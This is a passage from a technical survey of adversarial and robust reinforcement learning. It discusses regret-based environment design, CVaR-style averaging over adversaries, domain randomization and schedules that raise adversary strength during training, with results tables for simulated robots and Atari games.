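*Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) replaces the worst nearby state with an estimate of how likely each true state is. The agent minimizes the resulting error while maximizing its expected return, which removes the incentive to stand still.

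### When the estimate of regret is wrong

PAIRED and the Stackelberg method depend on the quality of their second agent. If that agent can't solve a hard task, the task looks impossible and the adversary gains nothing by proposing it. Dennis and colleagues ran into a related problem at the start of training. When they let the adversary fill the grid square by square, agents solved paths averaging about 2 in length, compared with about 15 under the original design. They suspect that random choices in this version produced mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent could learn and the adversary received no useful signal.

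Many later methods drop the second agent and estimate regret from the main agent's own record. One popular score subtracts the agent's predicted return from the highest return it has achieved in that environment. If the agent has never solved a maze, both returns may be close to zero, which makes the score close to zero even if a better agent could solve the maze.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared this score and another common one with the agent's success rate in 2,500 simulated robot-navigation tasks. The scores often favored tasks the agent had already mastered. Training on the true regret worked well in simpler problems where it could be calculated, so the fault was in the estimates of regret.

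Their alternative scores a task by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 at 90 per cent, and zero for tasks it always or never solves. This avoids estimating the best achievable return, but an impossible task gets the same score as a solvable one that the agent hasn't yet solved. Training on high-scoring tasks outperformed the regret-based methods in all four test domains.

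*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret from missed opportunities within a run. Suppose an agent starts with an expected return of 0.3, reaches a position worth 0.8 and then makes a mistake. If the environment is deterministic and the values are accurate, the best policy can earn at least 0.8 (ignoring discounting), so the regret is at least 0.5. Overestimated values can make an impossible environment look promising, so Mead and colleagues score any environment the agent has never solved as zero. The new estimate consistently improved on the older ones in their experiments.

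Another option is to compare the agent with a fixed reference. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) does this for driving, measuring regret against a reference planner under the same attack. If the attacks are also fixed, subtracting the reference's score doesn't change which policy is best, because that score doesn't depend on the agent. The subtraction can still reduce noise from differences in difficulty between traffic scenes. Regret can steer training away from impossible tasks only if it influences which tasks the agent trains on.

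*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) avoids estimating regret by learning which conditions are survivable. In a deterministic simulator, one safe run proves that a condition is survivable, but a crash may only mean that the policy is poor. The method trains on difficult conditions it has already survived and keeps exploring others. On hard conditions, its policies stayed safe across a range more than 50 per cent larger than the best existing method achieved. The approach suits tasks where the only goal is to avoid failure, because it doesn't measure how well the agent does otherwise.

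### Regret that no policy can remove

Even an exact measure of regret can mislead the adversary if the agent lacks information that the oracle has. In the version of the three-state example where p is fixed at 0 or 1, the most the agent can guarantee is 0.45 less than it could earn if it knew p from the start. Training can't remove this difference. The same problem arises when a robot can't observe its payload but the oracle has trained with that payload.

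*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how this can stall learning. In one example, the agent reaches a T-junction and has to guess which way the goal lies, earning 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The best guess earns 0 on average, so the regret is 1. Ordinary mazes, which the agent could learn to solve, have a regret of at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps proposing T-junctions, and the agent gets almost no practice in the mazes.

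ReMiDi trains the agent against a regret-maximizing adversary and then preserves the agent's behavior in the situations that arose. It repeats the process on environments that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. This keeps the original limit on worst-case regret while allowing the agent to improve elsewhere.

They tested it on simulated robots that trained both on walking with disturbed actions and on guessing a hidden correct action for a large reward or penalty. The table shows average returns for walking without disturbances, over ten random seeds.

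| Training method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Regret did no better than worst-case return because both adversaries concentrated on the guessing task. Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to produce this problem, and they note that it hasn't been serious in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations could have arisen in the earlier environments. This is easy to compute in these tests but may be impractical for a real robot.

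## Training against a mixture instead of the single worst case

Most of the adversaries described so far search for the single disturbance that best serves their objective. An agent can instead train against several disturbances and maximize an average of its returns. How cautious the agent becomes depends on which returns are included in the average.

### Why averaging limits the adversary

Suppose disturbance i occurs with probability pᵢ and leaves the agent with a return of Rᵢ. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure popular in finance, averages only the worst fraction q of outcomes. At q = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as q approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome. The same number is also the result of a limited adversary's best attack:

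$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(R)=\min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i R_i\qquad\text{with}\quad 0\le w_i\le \frac{p_i}{q},\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

This adversary can replace each probability pᵢ with a new one, wᵢ, but wᵢ cannot exceed pᵢ/q, as *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) explains. To do the most harm, it raises the probability of the lowest return to this cap, then the next lowest, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. Any other choice would shift probability from lower returns to higher ones. The total reaches 1 when the original probabilities of these outcomes add up to q, so the adversary keeps only the worst fraction q of outcomes, in their original proportions.

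In the bridge example, suppose there are ten equally likely adversaries, with ε = 0, 0.04, 0.08, ..., 0.36. Averaging over the worst three means q = 0.3, so the reweighting can raise each adversary's probability from 10 per cent to at most 33.3 per cent. All the weight then falls on the adversaries with ε = 0.28, 0.32 and 0.36.

| Policy | Average over all ten | Average over the worst three | Worst one |
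|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1.68 | −3.67 | −4.76 |
| Detour | 3.56 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| Staying put | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that guards against the worst adversary alone stays put, while one that averages over the worst three takes the detour.

Kim and Sreenath use a softer version of this idea, shifting training towards harmful simulators within a KL limit. A limit of log(10/3), or 1.20, is just large enough to allow the worst-three reweighting, but it also lets the adversary put 56 per cent of the weight on the single worst case, which lowers the value of the detour to 1.08. The cap of 1/q protects better when the uncertainty set contains one implausible disturbance.

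In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues extend the equivalence to decisions over time. Their adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step, and the product of its multipliers along any run must not exceed 1/q. They prove that the agent's expected return against this adversary equals its average return over the worst fraction q of undisturbed runs. With q = 0.05, the product can be at most 20, so the adversary can double the chance of a slip for four slips in a row (2⁴ = 16) but not for five. This limit works much like a strike budget, and the agent can again plan by adding the remaining allowance to the state. Applying the worst-fraction average separately at every step would bring back a rectangular adversary and its pessimism.

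### Domain randomization

*Domain randomization*, a baseline in several of the earlier experiments, averages over parameter values that the simulator draws from ranges the engineer chooses. This corresponds to q = 1, where the adversary can't change any probability, so a fatal combination of parameters is weighted only by how often the simulator draws it.

Vinitsky and colleagues found that randomizing the training conditions can reduce performance even on those same conditions. For HalfCheetah, they multiplied friction by a factor between 0.1 and 0.9 and torso mass by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Across those ranges, the randomized policy scored 3,864 on average, while a policy trained without randomization scored 5,659. The randomized policy did well at low friction and much worse elsewhere.

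Training on an average lets an agent sacrifice some conditions for others, but this can't fully explain the result, since the other policy had the higher average. The learner must also have failed to find the best policy for its own objective. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method they tested. They also point to EPOpt, a 2016 method that trains only on the small percentage of parameter draws where the agent does worst, which makes its objective a conditional value at risk (CVaR).

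With averaging, the engineer still has to choose an uncertainty set by deciding how wide the ranges should be. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths on simulated control tasks. A narrow range often improved performance under changed dynamics, but widening it could undo some of the gain. The best width depended on the task and the learning algorithm.

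*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports that a walking humanoid's forward speed error was 0.35 meters per second with narrow randomization ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with ranges tuned for the robot. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The paper attributes the worse performance with very wide ranges to conservative behavior, so training for average performance can also produce an over-cautious policy.

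Domain randomization remains competitive with newer methods. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robust methods under a common set of disturbances. Domain randomization combined with SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed commands, while a method that trains against an observation adversary did best under disturbed observations and actions. However, the paper's version of the standard adversarial loop uses different learning algorithms from SAC, so the algorithm may account for part of domain randomization's lead. The robust methods' average lead over standard training fell from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest.

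### Populations of learned adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues train a population of adversaries alongside the agent and pick one at random for each run, so that the agent does not learn to counter only one adversary's habitual push. If the agent learns to cancel a push from the north, another adversary can exploit this by pushing from the south. Each adversary learns only from its own runs. The objective does not reward the adversaries for being different, so their variety comes from random starting parameters and noise in training.

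The equivalence with a limited adversary doesn't fully hold for learned adversaries, because it assumes a fixed list of disturbances and learned adversaries can change. If all of them found the most harmful disturbance for the current agent, the average harm over any number of them would equal the worst case. A population therefore makes the agent less cautious only if some of its members do less harm than the worst case.

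Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by swapping adversaries between training runs with different random seeds. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries were generally robust to all of them.

The next table shows average returns over ten seeds in eight new environments per robot, where different parts of the robot had unusually high or low friction.

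| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries made a large difference on Hopper, a modest one on HalfCheetah and almost none on Ant. On Hopper, robustness rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then generally declined as more were added. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant, so each adversary in a larger population got less of it. They suspect that the agent learned to exploit undertrained adversaries.

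### Averaging over the worst few

Averaging over a whole population can give too little weight to its most dangerous members. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, average over the worst k instead. They used ten adversaries with k = 3:

1. Run the agent against all ten adversaries and estimate its return against each.
2. Update the three adversaries that do the most harm, and leave the other seven unchanged.
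3. Rank all ten again, and train the agent on runs against the three that are now worst.
4. Repeat until the agent's policy settles.

A group of adversaries also makes the search for the worst case more thorough. If a randomly chosen adversary has a one-in-five chance of being close to the worst, a group of ten will include at least one that is 89 per cent of the time. This better search strengthens the adversary, while averaging over the group weakens it.

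The table gives returns on a normalized scale, first without disturbance and then against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| One adversary | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.34 |
| Average over all ten | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| Average over the worst three | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

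Averaging over the worst three gave much better protection while barely reducing undisturbed return. But the results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.44 for the undisturbed Walker2d score. When Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, the method kept its advantage under attack on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but a single adversary did just as well on Hopper (0.88 versus 0.87).

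The choice of which adversaries to update also matters. On Hopper, updating all ten instead of the worst three lowered the score under attack from 0.84 to 0.63. One plausible reason is that leaving seven unchanged keeps the group varied. These comparisons favor k = 3 over averaging all ten, but they don't show whether k = 2 or k = 5 would work better.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, give a reason not to rely on weak adversaries to offset an oversized uncertainty set. Training is too optimistic when the adversary misses the worst case and too pessimistic when the set includes implausible disturbances, and they observe that these errors don't cancel out. Their newer method optimizes a distribution of adversaries and trains the agent to raise the lower quantile of its returns.

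### Mixing the worst case into the value estimate

Averaging can also be used within the agent's value estimates. In *temporal-difference learning*, the agent updates a state's value using the immediate reward and its current estimate of the next state's value. A worst-case version replaces the next state with the lowest-valued state within a small distance of it. Lien, Hsieh and Wang (2023) argue in *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization* that this substitution makes policies severely over-conservative because each pessimistic estimate feeds into the next.

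A corridor of five cells shows how this happens. The last cell is the goal, worth 10, the other cells start with a value of 0, and γ is 0.9. A step to the right from the fourth cell leads to the goal, but if the adversary can shift the agent by one cell, the update uses the lowest value within one cell of the goal, which is the fourth cell's own value of 0. The fourth cell therefore stays at 0, and so do the cells before it, which is correct if the adversary can push the agent back at every step.

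In a similar grid world, Lien and colleagues placed a trap with a reward of −10 and a goal with a reward of 0. After 12 training iterations, the agent trained against the worst case was heading for the trap.

Their *relaxed* method blends the two next states:

$$V(s)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\bigl[\alpha\,V(s')+(1-\alpha)\,V(\tilde s)\bigr]$$

Here α is the weight on the undisturbed next state, so α = 1 removes the adversary and α = 0 restores the worst case. With α = 0.5, the values of the fourth and third cells in the corridor settle at 8.18 and 6.69, compared with 9 and 8.1 without an adversary, and the agent can now reach the goal. The mixture resembles the R-contamination set with R = 1 − α, except that the adversary can only send the agent to a nearby state.

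Lien and colleagues also prove a link with domain randomization. If the size of the state disturbance varies at random up to some maximum, then for any distribution of sizes, some α gives the agent the same expected return as the random disturbances do. Such an α exists because the average return under random disturbances lies between the undisturbed and worst-case returns, and lowering α from 1 to 0 moves the return continuously from one to the other. The matching α can differ between policies.

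The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current α and adjusting α to raise a lower bound on the worst-case return. The bound is mainly useful for choosing which way to adjust α, because it subtracts a penalty proportional to α/(1 − γ)³, and at γ = 0.99 dividing by (1 − γ)³ multiplies the penalty by a million.

The next table compares the method with PPO and with an earlier method that trains only on the worst nearby states. Each cell gives the return without disturbance, then the return under a state attack of the size shown, averaged over five seeds and 50 starting states.

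| Robot (attack size) | PPO | Worst case only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.015) | 5,286 / 1,996 | 6,157 / 1,795 | 6,146 / 3,087 |
| Hopper (0.002) | 3,330 / 494 | 2,644 / 773 | 3,301 / 1,244 |
| Walker2d (0.002) | 3,781 / 763 | 4,313 / 985 | 4,608 / 2,160 |
| Ant (0.03) | 6,075 / 1,016 | 5,915 / 831 | 6,022 / 1,038 |
| Humanoid (0.005) | 5,357 / 1,802 | 5,410 / 1,783 | 5,355 / 2,537 |

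Training only on the worst case substantially reduced the return without disturbances on just one robot, Hopper, but on three of the five robots it gave no more protection than ordinary PPO. The mixture did much better under attack on every robot except Ant. One weakness of the test is that each attack relied on the value function of the policy it targeted, so a policy with poor value estimates may have faced a milder attack.

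Adjusting α during training also beat fixing it at 0.5. Under the same attacks, the fixed version scored 2,743 on HalfCheetah, 795 on Hopper and 1,520 on Walker2d. The adjusted α is still the same in every state. Lien and colleagues suggest letting it vary by state, because some states are harder than others.

### Keeping several policies and choosing later

All these methods commit to one policy before the agent is deployed. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, instead train several policies and let the agent learn which to use. Their adversary can perturb observations within a fixed norm ball, but may attack weakly, intermittently or not at all.

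They measure success by regret over T episodes:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[J(\pi,\nu_t)-J(\pi_t,\nu_t)\bigr]$$

where νₜ is the attack in episode t, πₜ is the policy the agent used, and J is the expected return. The comparison is with the single policy that would have done best over the whole period, against the attacks that actually occurred.

The agent needs policies that suit different attacks. A policy is *non-dominated* if no other policy, or random mixture of policies, does at least as well against every attack. In the bridge example, the bridge, the detour and staying put are all non-dominated, since each is the best choice at some ε. Training adds one policy at a time, alongside an attacker that searches for conditions where the new policy most outperforms the existing ones.

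In use, the agent draws a policy at random for each episode and observes the total reward. An algorithm called EXP3 then increases the probability of policies that have earned high rewards, with a correction for how often the agent has tried each one. With K policies, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall per episode relative to the best of the K is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

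With five policies, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 20 per cent of the maximum return after 800 episodes, and at most 5 per cent after about 12,900. Adaptation was faster in practice. In tests on Ant with several unknown but fixed attackers, the agent identified the best policy within about 800 episodes.

The next table compares a collection of five policies with WocaR, the worst-case method from the highway experiments. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return across four kinds of attack.

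| Robot | WocaR | Five policies with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The method improved both numbers on every robot, though only slightly on Hopper. Training took about twice as long as with earlier methods. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under the strongest attack, and going from five to seven added little. On Ant, the adaptive agent kept a higher average reward when the attacker switched on and off, even when the attack and the pause each lasted only 100 episodes.

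Adaptation requires repeated episodes and conditions that last long enough to learn from. A robot that breaks in its first bad fall cannot try another policy. If the attack changes completely every episode, even the best single policy may do badly, so low regret relative to that policy does not guarantee good performance.

The agent also can't choose a policy that it never trained. Liu and colleagues prove that in some problems, any small collection of policies falls short of the best possible policy against some attack. In their example, the attacker chooses separately at each of H steps whether to show the agent the true state or swap two states. Covering every pattern takes 2^H policies, or about a million for 20 steps. With fewer, the shortfall against some attack is at least a quarter of one step's reward.

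Searching through all possible policies during use doesn't solve the problem. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the attacker shows the agent the same meaningless observation at every step, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. With two actions and 20 steps, the agent may have to try about a million sequences. They note that the example only works if both the rewards and the effects of actions differ greatly between the true state and the false one. So the result may not apply to a robot whose sensor errors are small and whose motion changes smoothly with its state.

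## Raising the strength as the agent learns

Most of the limits described so far stay fixed throughout training, although the agent improves. An untrained agent fails even without an adversary, so a disturbance that gives a skilled agent good practice can be too strong for an untrained one to learn from.

The detour from the bridge example shows how this happens. Suppose a beginner slips on its own with probability 0.3 at each of the five exposed steps, on top of the adversary's ε. The detour is then worth 8 × [0.7(1 − ε)]⁵. Without an adversary this is 1.34, which is more than the 1 it gets for staying put. At ε = 0.2 the detour is worth only 0.44, so the beginner stays put and never practices it. An agent that had stopped slipping would earn 2.62 at the same ε. An agent that faces this budget from the start may therefore never learn the detour, even though the budget suits the end of training.

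For an agent that slips 30 per cent of the time, the detour beats staying put only up to an ε of 0.06. This limit rises to 0.18 for an agent that slips 20 per cent of the time, 0.27 at 10 per cent and 0.34 for one that never slips. A *strength curriculum* is a schedule that tries to follow this limit as the agent learns. The usual alternative is to try many fixed strengths and keep the best. Schott, Delas and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and still leaves the strength fixed while the agent improves. Regret-based adversaries also tend to generate harder tasks as the agent improves, but only as a by-product of their objective.

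### Fixed schedules

The idea came from image recognition. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) trains a classifier against a weak attack, then strengthens the attack once the classifier is accurate against it, up to a limit chosen in advance. It starts with a weak attack because classifiers trained on a strong one from the start seemed to overfit to it. *Ignition Phase* (2025) later found that classifiers trained with such a curriculum often did better on unaltered images than ordinary adversarially trained ones, but could be less robust under attack.

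Sheng and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2022, with a schedule that raises the adversary's strength linearly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) tests a version with 200 training iterations. The adversary's strength is zero for the first 40, rises steadily over the next 120, and stays at its maximum for the last 40.

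Roboticists use similar schedules without a learned adversary. *ADAPT* (2026) first trains a humanoid to walk undisturbed, then applies increasing external forces to selected parts of its body. In both stages, the policy receives an estimate of the disturbance as an input. The forces differ so much between stages that the usual way of rescaling inputs works poorly, so the method needs a separate way to rescale the disturbance estimate.

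A fixed schedule strengthens the adversary whether or not the agent has coped with the previous stage. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, studied this in Atari games, where the adversary alters each pixel's brightness, measured from 0 to 255. They report that simply raising the attack size works "extremely poorly" in deep reinforcement learning. Their method trains several times at each stage and passes only the best policy on to the next. It can also skip stages that the policy already handles. In Pong, it produced nearly flawless play when attacks changed pixel brightness by up to 25 levels, while the best earlier method tolerated changes of about 5.

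The next table isolates the effect of repeating a stage. Both schedules start from a policy trained with RADIAL, raise the attack strength one level at a time, and use the same training method. The first trains once per stage, while the second trains up to three times, stopping early if the score without disturbances stays above a threshold.

| Game and attack size | One run per stage | Up to three runs per stage |
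|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, none | 1,272 | 1,226 |
| BankHeist, 5 levels | 1,168 | 1,226 |
| BankHeist, 10 levels | 60 | 1,224 |
| BankHeist, 15 levels | 9 | 229 |
| Freeway, none | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| Freeway, 10 levels | 9.7 | 33.4 |
| Freeway, 15 levels | 11.6 | 25.9 |
| Freeway, 20 levels | 18.0 | 21.2 |

The two schedules produce similar undisturbed scores, but the second gives far more protection at moderate attack sizes. Training results vary from run to run, and a schedule with one run per stage has to start each stage from whatever policy the previous one produced. Wu and Vorobeychik also found that policies with a high undisturbed score were more stable in later stages, so lowering that score early can reduce robustness later. The second schedule needs up to three times as much training per stage.

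### Feedback from the agent's actions

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, adjust the adversary's strength during a single training run. They use the blended model of Tessler and colleagues, with ε as the weight on the adversary's action. Fixing ε at 0.2 sharply reduced the undisturbed return on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Fixing it at 0.01 preserved the return, but the policies usually performed worse when the robot's mass changed.

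Their method, A2P-SAC, compares the current distance d between the agent's action and the adversary's with a running average d̄ of earlier distances. If d is below the average, ε rises. If d is above it, ε falls. The running average is updated by

$$\bar d_{\text{new}}=m\,\bar d_{\text{old}}+(1-m)\,d$$

where m, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the past gets. The paper's explanation points the other way, since it describes weakening the attack when the actions are close. The formula makes more sense. The adversary moves the executed action by εd, so raising ε when d shrinks keeps the actual disturbance roughly steady. The agent's return does not enter the formula, so the strength need not rise as the agent gets better.

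Liu, Kuang and Wang trained on four simulated robots with five random starts each, then tested 121 combinations of mass and friction per robot. A2P-SAC nearly matched plain SAC's return in training and beat both SAC and a version with a fixed ε in the altered environments, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. It also beat a version that drew ε at random, which suggests that adjusting ε does more than add variety.

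A test of different values of m on Hopper makes it less clear how much the feedback helps. The best setting, m = 0.5, scored 3,043 undisturbed and 2,621 under an attack on the observations. With m = 1, the running average stays at its starting value of 0, so every distance counts as above average and the formula should drive ε down to zero. This setting still scored 2,972 and 2,566, and the differences from the best setting are well within the variation between runs. If the code follows the formula, training against an adversary whose strength falls to zero worked about as well in this test as training against one whose strength adapts.

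### An adversary that starts out random

Reddi and colleagues keep the adversary's maximum force fixed throughout training and gradually make it better at choosing harmful pushes. It chooses almost at random at first, but by the end it should choose the most harmful push every time. Economists call the imperfect choices in between *bounded rationality*.

The method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), adds an entropy term for each player to the usual objective:

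$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\pi,\nu)+\tau_\pi H(\pi)-\tau_\nu H(\nu)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, ν the adversary's and J the agent's return. The entropy H measures how random a policy is and is highest when every action is equally likely. The adversary is minimizing, so subtracting its entropy rewards it for acting randomly. The coefficient τ_ν is the *adversary temperature*. At a given state s, the adversary's best policy picks each push b with probability proportional to

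$$e^{-Q(s,b)/\tau_\nu}$$

where Q(s, b) is the agent's expected return after that push. This has the same form as the KL penalty β from earlier, with a uniform choice as the starting distribution.

Suppose the adversary can choose between two pushes, one that leaves the agent with a return of 10 and another that leaves it with 6. At a temperature of 20, the adversary picks the more harmful push 55 per cent of the time. At 4 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and at 1, 98 per cent. At very high temperatures, its choices are effectively random, so the agent faces an ordinary learning problem with added noise. As the temperature approaches zero, the game becomes the usual zero-sum one. Lowering the temperature during training therefore moves the agent gradually from the easier problem to the harder one.

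The algorithm sets the pace by watching the agent's return. Each iteration draws several temperatures from a gamma distribution p, lets both players learn at those temperatures, and then updates the distribution by solving

$$\min_{p}\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb E_{\tau\sim p}[J(\tau)]\ge\xi,\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\le 0.5$$

The objective pulls the temperatures towards a target distribution concentrated near zero. The first constraint keeps the agent's average return above a threshold ξ, and the second prevents sudden jumps. On a hopping task with ξ = 5, the temperature fell while the agent's return was above the threshold and held or rose when it was below.

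When Reddi and colleagues made the limit on jumps too tight, the temperature fell so slowly that the adversary was still partly random at the end. A limit that was too loose let the adversary change faster than the agent could adapt, so the agent's return dropped and the schedule stalled. They used the same limit for every task but set ξ separately for each.

The experiments started much further from pure randomness than the theory suggests. In the published settings, the first distribution has an average temperature of 0.05 and the target has an average of 0.001. Under the formula, an adversary at 0.05 chooses a push about seven times as often as one that lowers the agent's return by 0.1 less. A new adversary also hasn't yet learned which pushes do harm, which probably accounts for some of its early randomness.

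*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same scheme to a four-legged robot. The adversary is a moving obstacle that wanders at first and later learns to get in the robot's way. The obstacle therefore becomes harder to avoid as training goes on, even if its size stays the same.

### Temperature against force

Reddi and colleagues also built a *force curriculum* to compare with their method. It uses the same kind of distribution and the same thresholds and update, but gradually raises the adversary's maximum force instead of lowering its temperature. The table shows percentage changes from plain SAC on 15 control problems in the MuJoCo simulator, with ten random seeds each. Performance is the score on the unaltered robot, and robustness is the score without an adversary when properties such as mass and friction vary.

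| Training method | What changes during training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial loop | No schedule | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | Random noise in the learning updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Linear schedule | Force, on a fixed timetable | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | Force, depending on the agent's return | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | Temperature, depending on the agent's return | +4.2% | +48.7% |

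The force curriculum did worse on both measures than the standard loop, which has no schedule. The linear schedule gained about as much robustness as the standard loop but lost much more performance. It also used a different kind of adversary, which searched for a harmful change to the agent's action instead of learning to push on the robot, so the schedule alone may not explain its result. The comparison between QARL and the force curriculum is less affected by such differences.

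The difference plausibly comes from what the agent experiences early in training. Under the force curriculum, the agent first meets weak pushes that the adversary aims as well as it can. The agent can learn a specific counter to these pushes, and then has to relearn as the force grows. Under QARL, it first meets large pushes from many directions, much as in domain randomization, and the adversary targets the agent's weaknesses later. Reddi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

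In a maze task, a four-legged robot has to cross a zone where the adversary can blow a strong sideways wind. Standard adversarial training got stuck on a poor policy. The QARL agent learned to anchor itself with one leg while walking with the others, and it could still cross when the wind was four times as strong as in training. The force curriculum was the only other method that sometimes managed this, so the study also gives some support to scheduling the size of the adversary's force.

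QARL still requires choosing a final strength. Reddi and colleagues set the maximum force by hand for each robot, from 0.0005 for a double pendulum to 600 for the maze. They used small values on sensitive robots because larger values caused total collapse.

### Letting the budget follow its own cost

Satheesh and colleagues apply a schedule to the KL budget ε. Their method, DR-SPCRL, uses the dual variable β, the rate at which the worst-case value falls as ε grows. A high β means that more robustness would be expensive for the current policy. After each round of training, the method updates the budget as follows:

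$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t-\lambda\Bigl[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\beta]+2\alpha\,(\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{\text{budget}})\Bigr]$$

Here ε_budget is the target, λ is the step size and α controls the strength of the pull toward the target. The average β comes from the agent's recent experience. The first term in the brackets pushes ε down, and the second pulls it up while it is below the target. The method also keeps ε between 0 and ε_budget.

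The budget stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at

$$\varepsilon^*=\varepsilon_{\text{budget}}-\frac{\gamma\,\mathbb E[\beta]}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

Because β is positive, the schedule settles below its target. For example, with γ = 0.99, a target of 1, α = 10 and an average β of 0.1, it settles at about 0.5. Raising α to 100 brings this value up to 0.95, but the schedule then responds little to the agent's performance. The convergence theorem of Satheesh and colleagues includes a corresponding error term that longer training does not remove.

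If β stays constant, each update shrinks the distance to ε* by the factor 1 − 2αλ, so the pace depends only on α and λ. The value of β determines where the schedule stops, and the feedback affects the pace only when β changes during training.

Satheesh and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that the agent has mastered the current budget, but it can also mean that the agent has little to lose. If a collapsed policy does equally badly from every state, the adversary gains nothing by changing where the agent goes next, so β is close to zero and the rule raises the budget further. QARL avoids this mistake because it checks the return itself. β also scales with the units of reward, so the stopping point depends on those units, as does the effect of a fixed KL penalty.

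### Results with a self-paced budget

Satheesh and colleagues tested the method on four robots with three learning algorithms, five random seeds and a million training steps. The target budget was 1, which is large enough for an adversary to turn any outcome with a nominal probability of at least 37 per cent into a certainty. The tests used natural disturbances instead of an adversary: random noise in the observations, random replacement of actions, and changes to the robot's physical parameters. They measure resistance to noise, so they don't show what a deliberate attack could do.

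The next table gives average returns for PPO with observation noise of standard deviation 0.1. The fixed budget is 1 throughout training, and the linear schedule rises from 0 to 1.

| Robot | Plain PPO | Fixed budget | Linear schedule | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,280 | 1,041 | 946 | 2,185 |
| Walker2d | 732 | 365 | 545 | 1,071 |
| Humanoid | 208 | 134 | 229 | 333 |
| Hopper | 465 | 39 | 157 | 831 |

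On Hopper, robust training with the budget fixed at its full value earned less than a tenth of the return of ordinary training under noise. It also lowered nominal return. The learning curve stayed flat, and with physical parameters varied by only 10 per cent the agent scored 529, against 1,083 for plain PPO. Satheesh and colleagues call such policies overly conservative, but doing badly both with and without noise looks more like training collapse than a trade of nominal return for robustness.

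The damage from the fixed budget depended on the learning algorithm. With DDPG, another standard algorithm, the fixed budget scored slightly higher than ordinary training on the same Hopper test (281 against 257), and the self-paced budget reached 648. Across all robots, algorithms and disturbances, the self-paced method was first or second in 154 of 180 comparisons. Many individual results are uncertain because the experiments used only five seeds. For example, the 95 per cent interval for the self-paced method's Hopper score of 831 with PPO is 466 to 1,196 and overlaps the interval for plain PPO.

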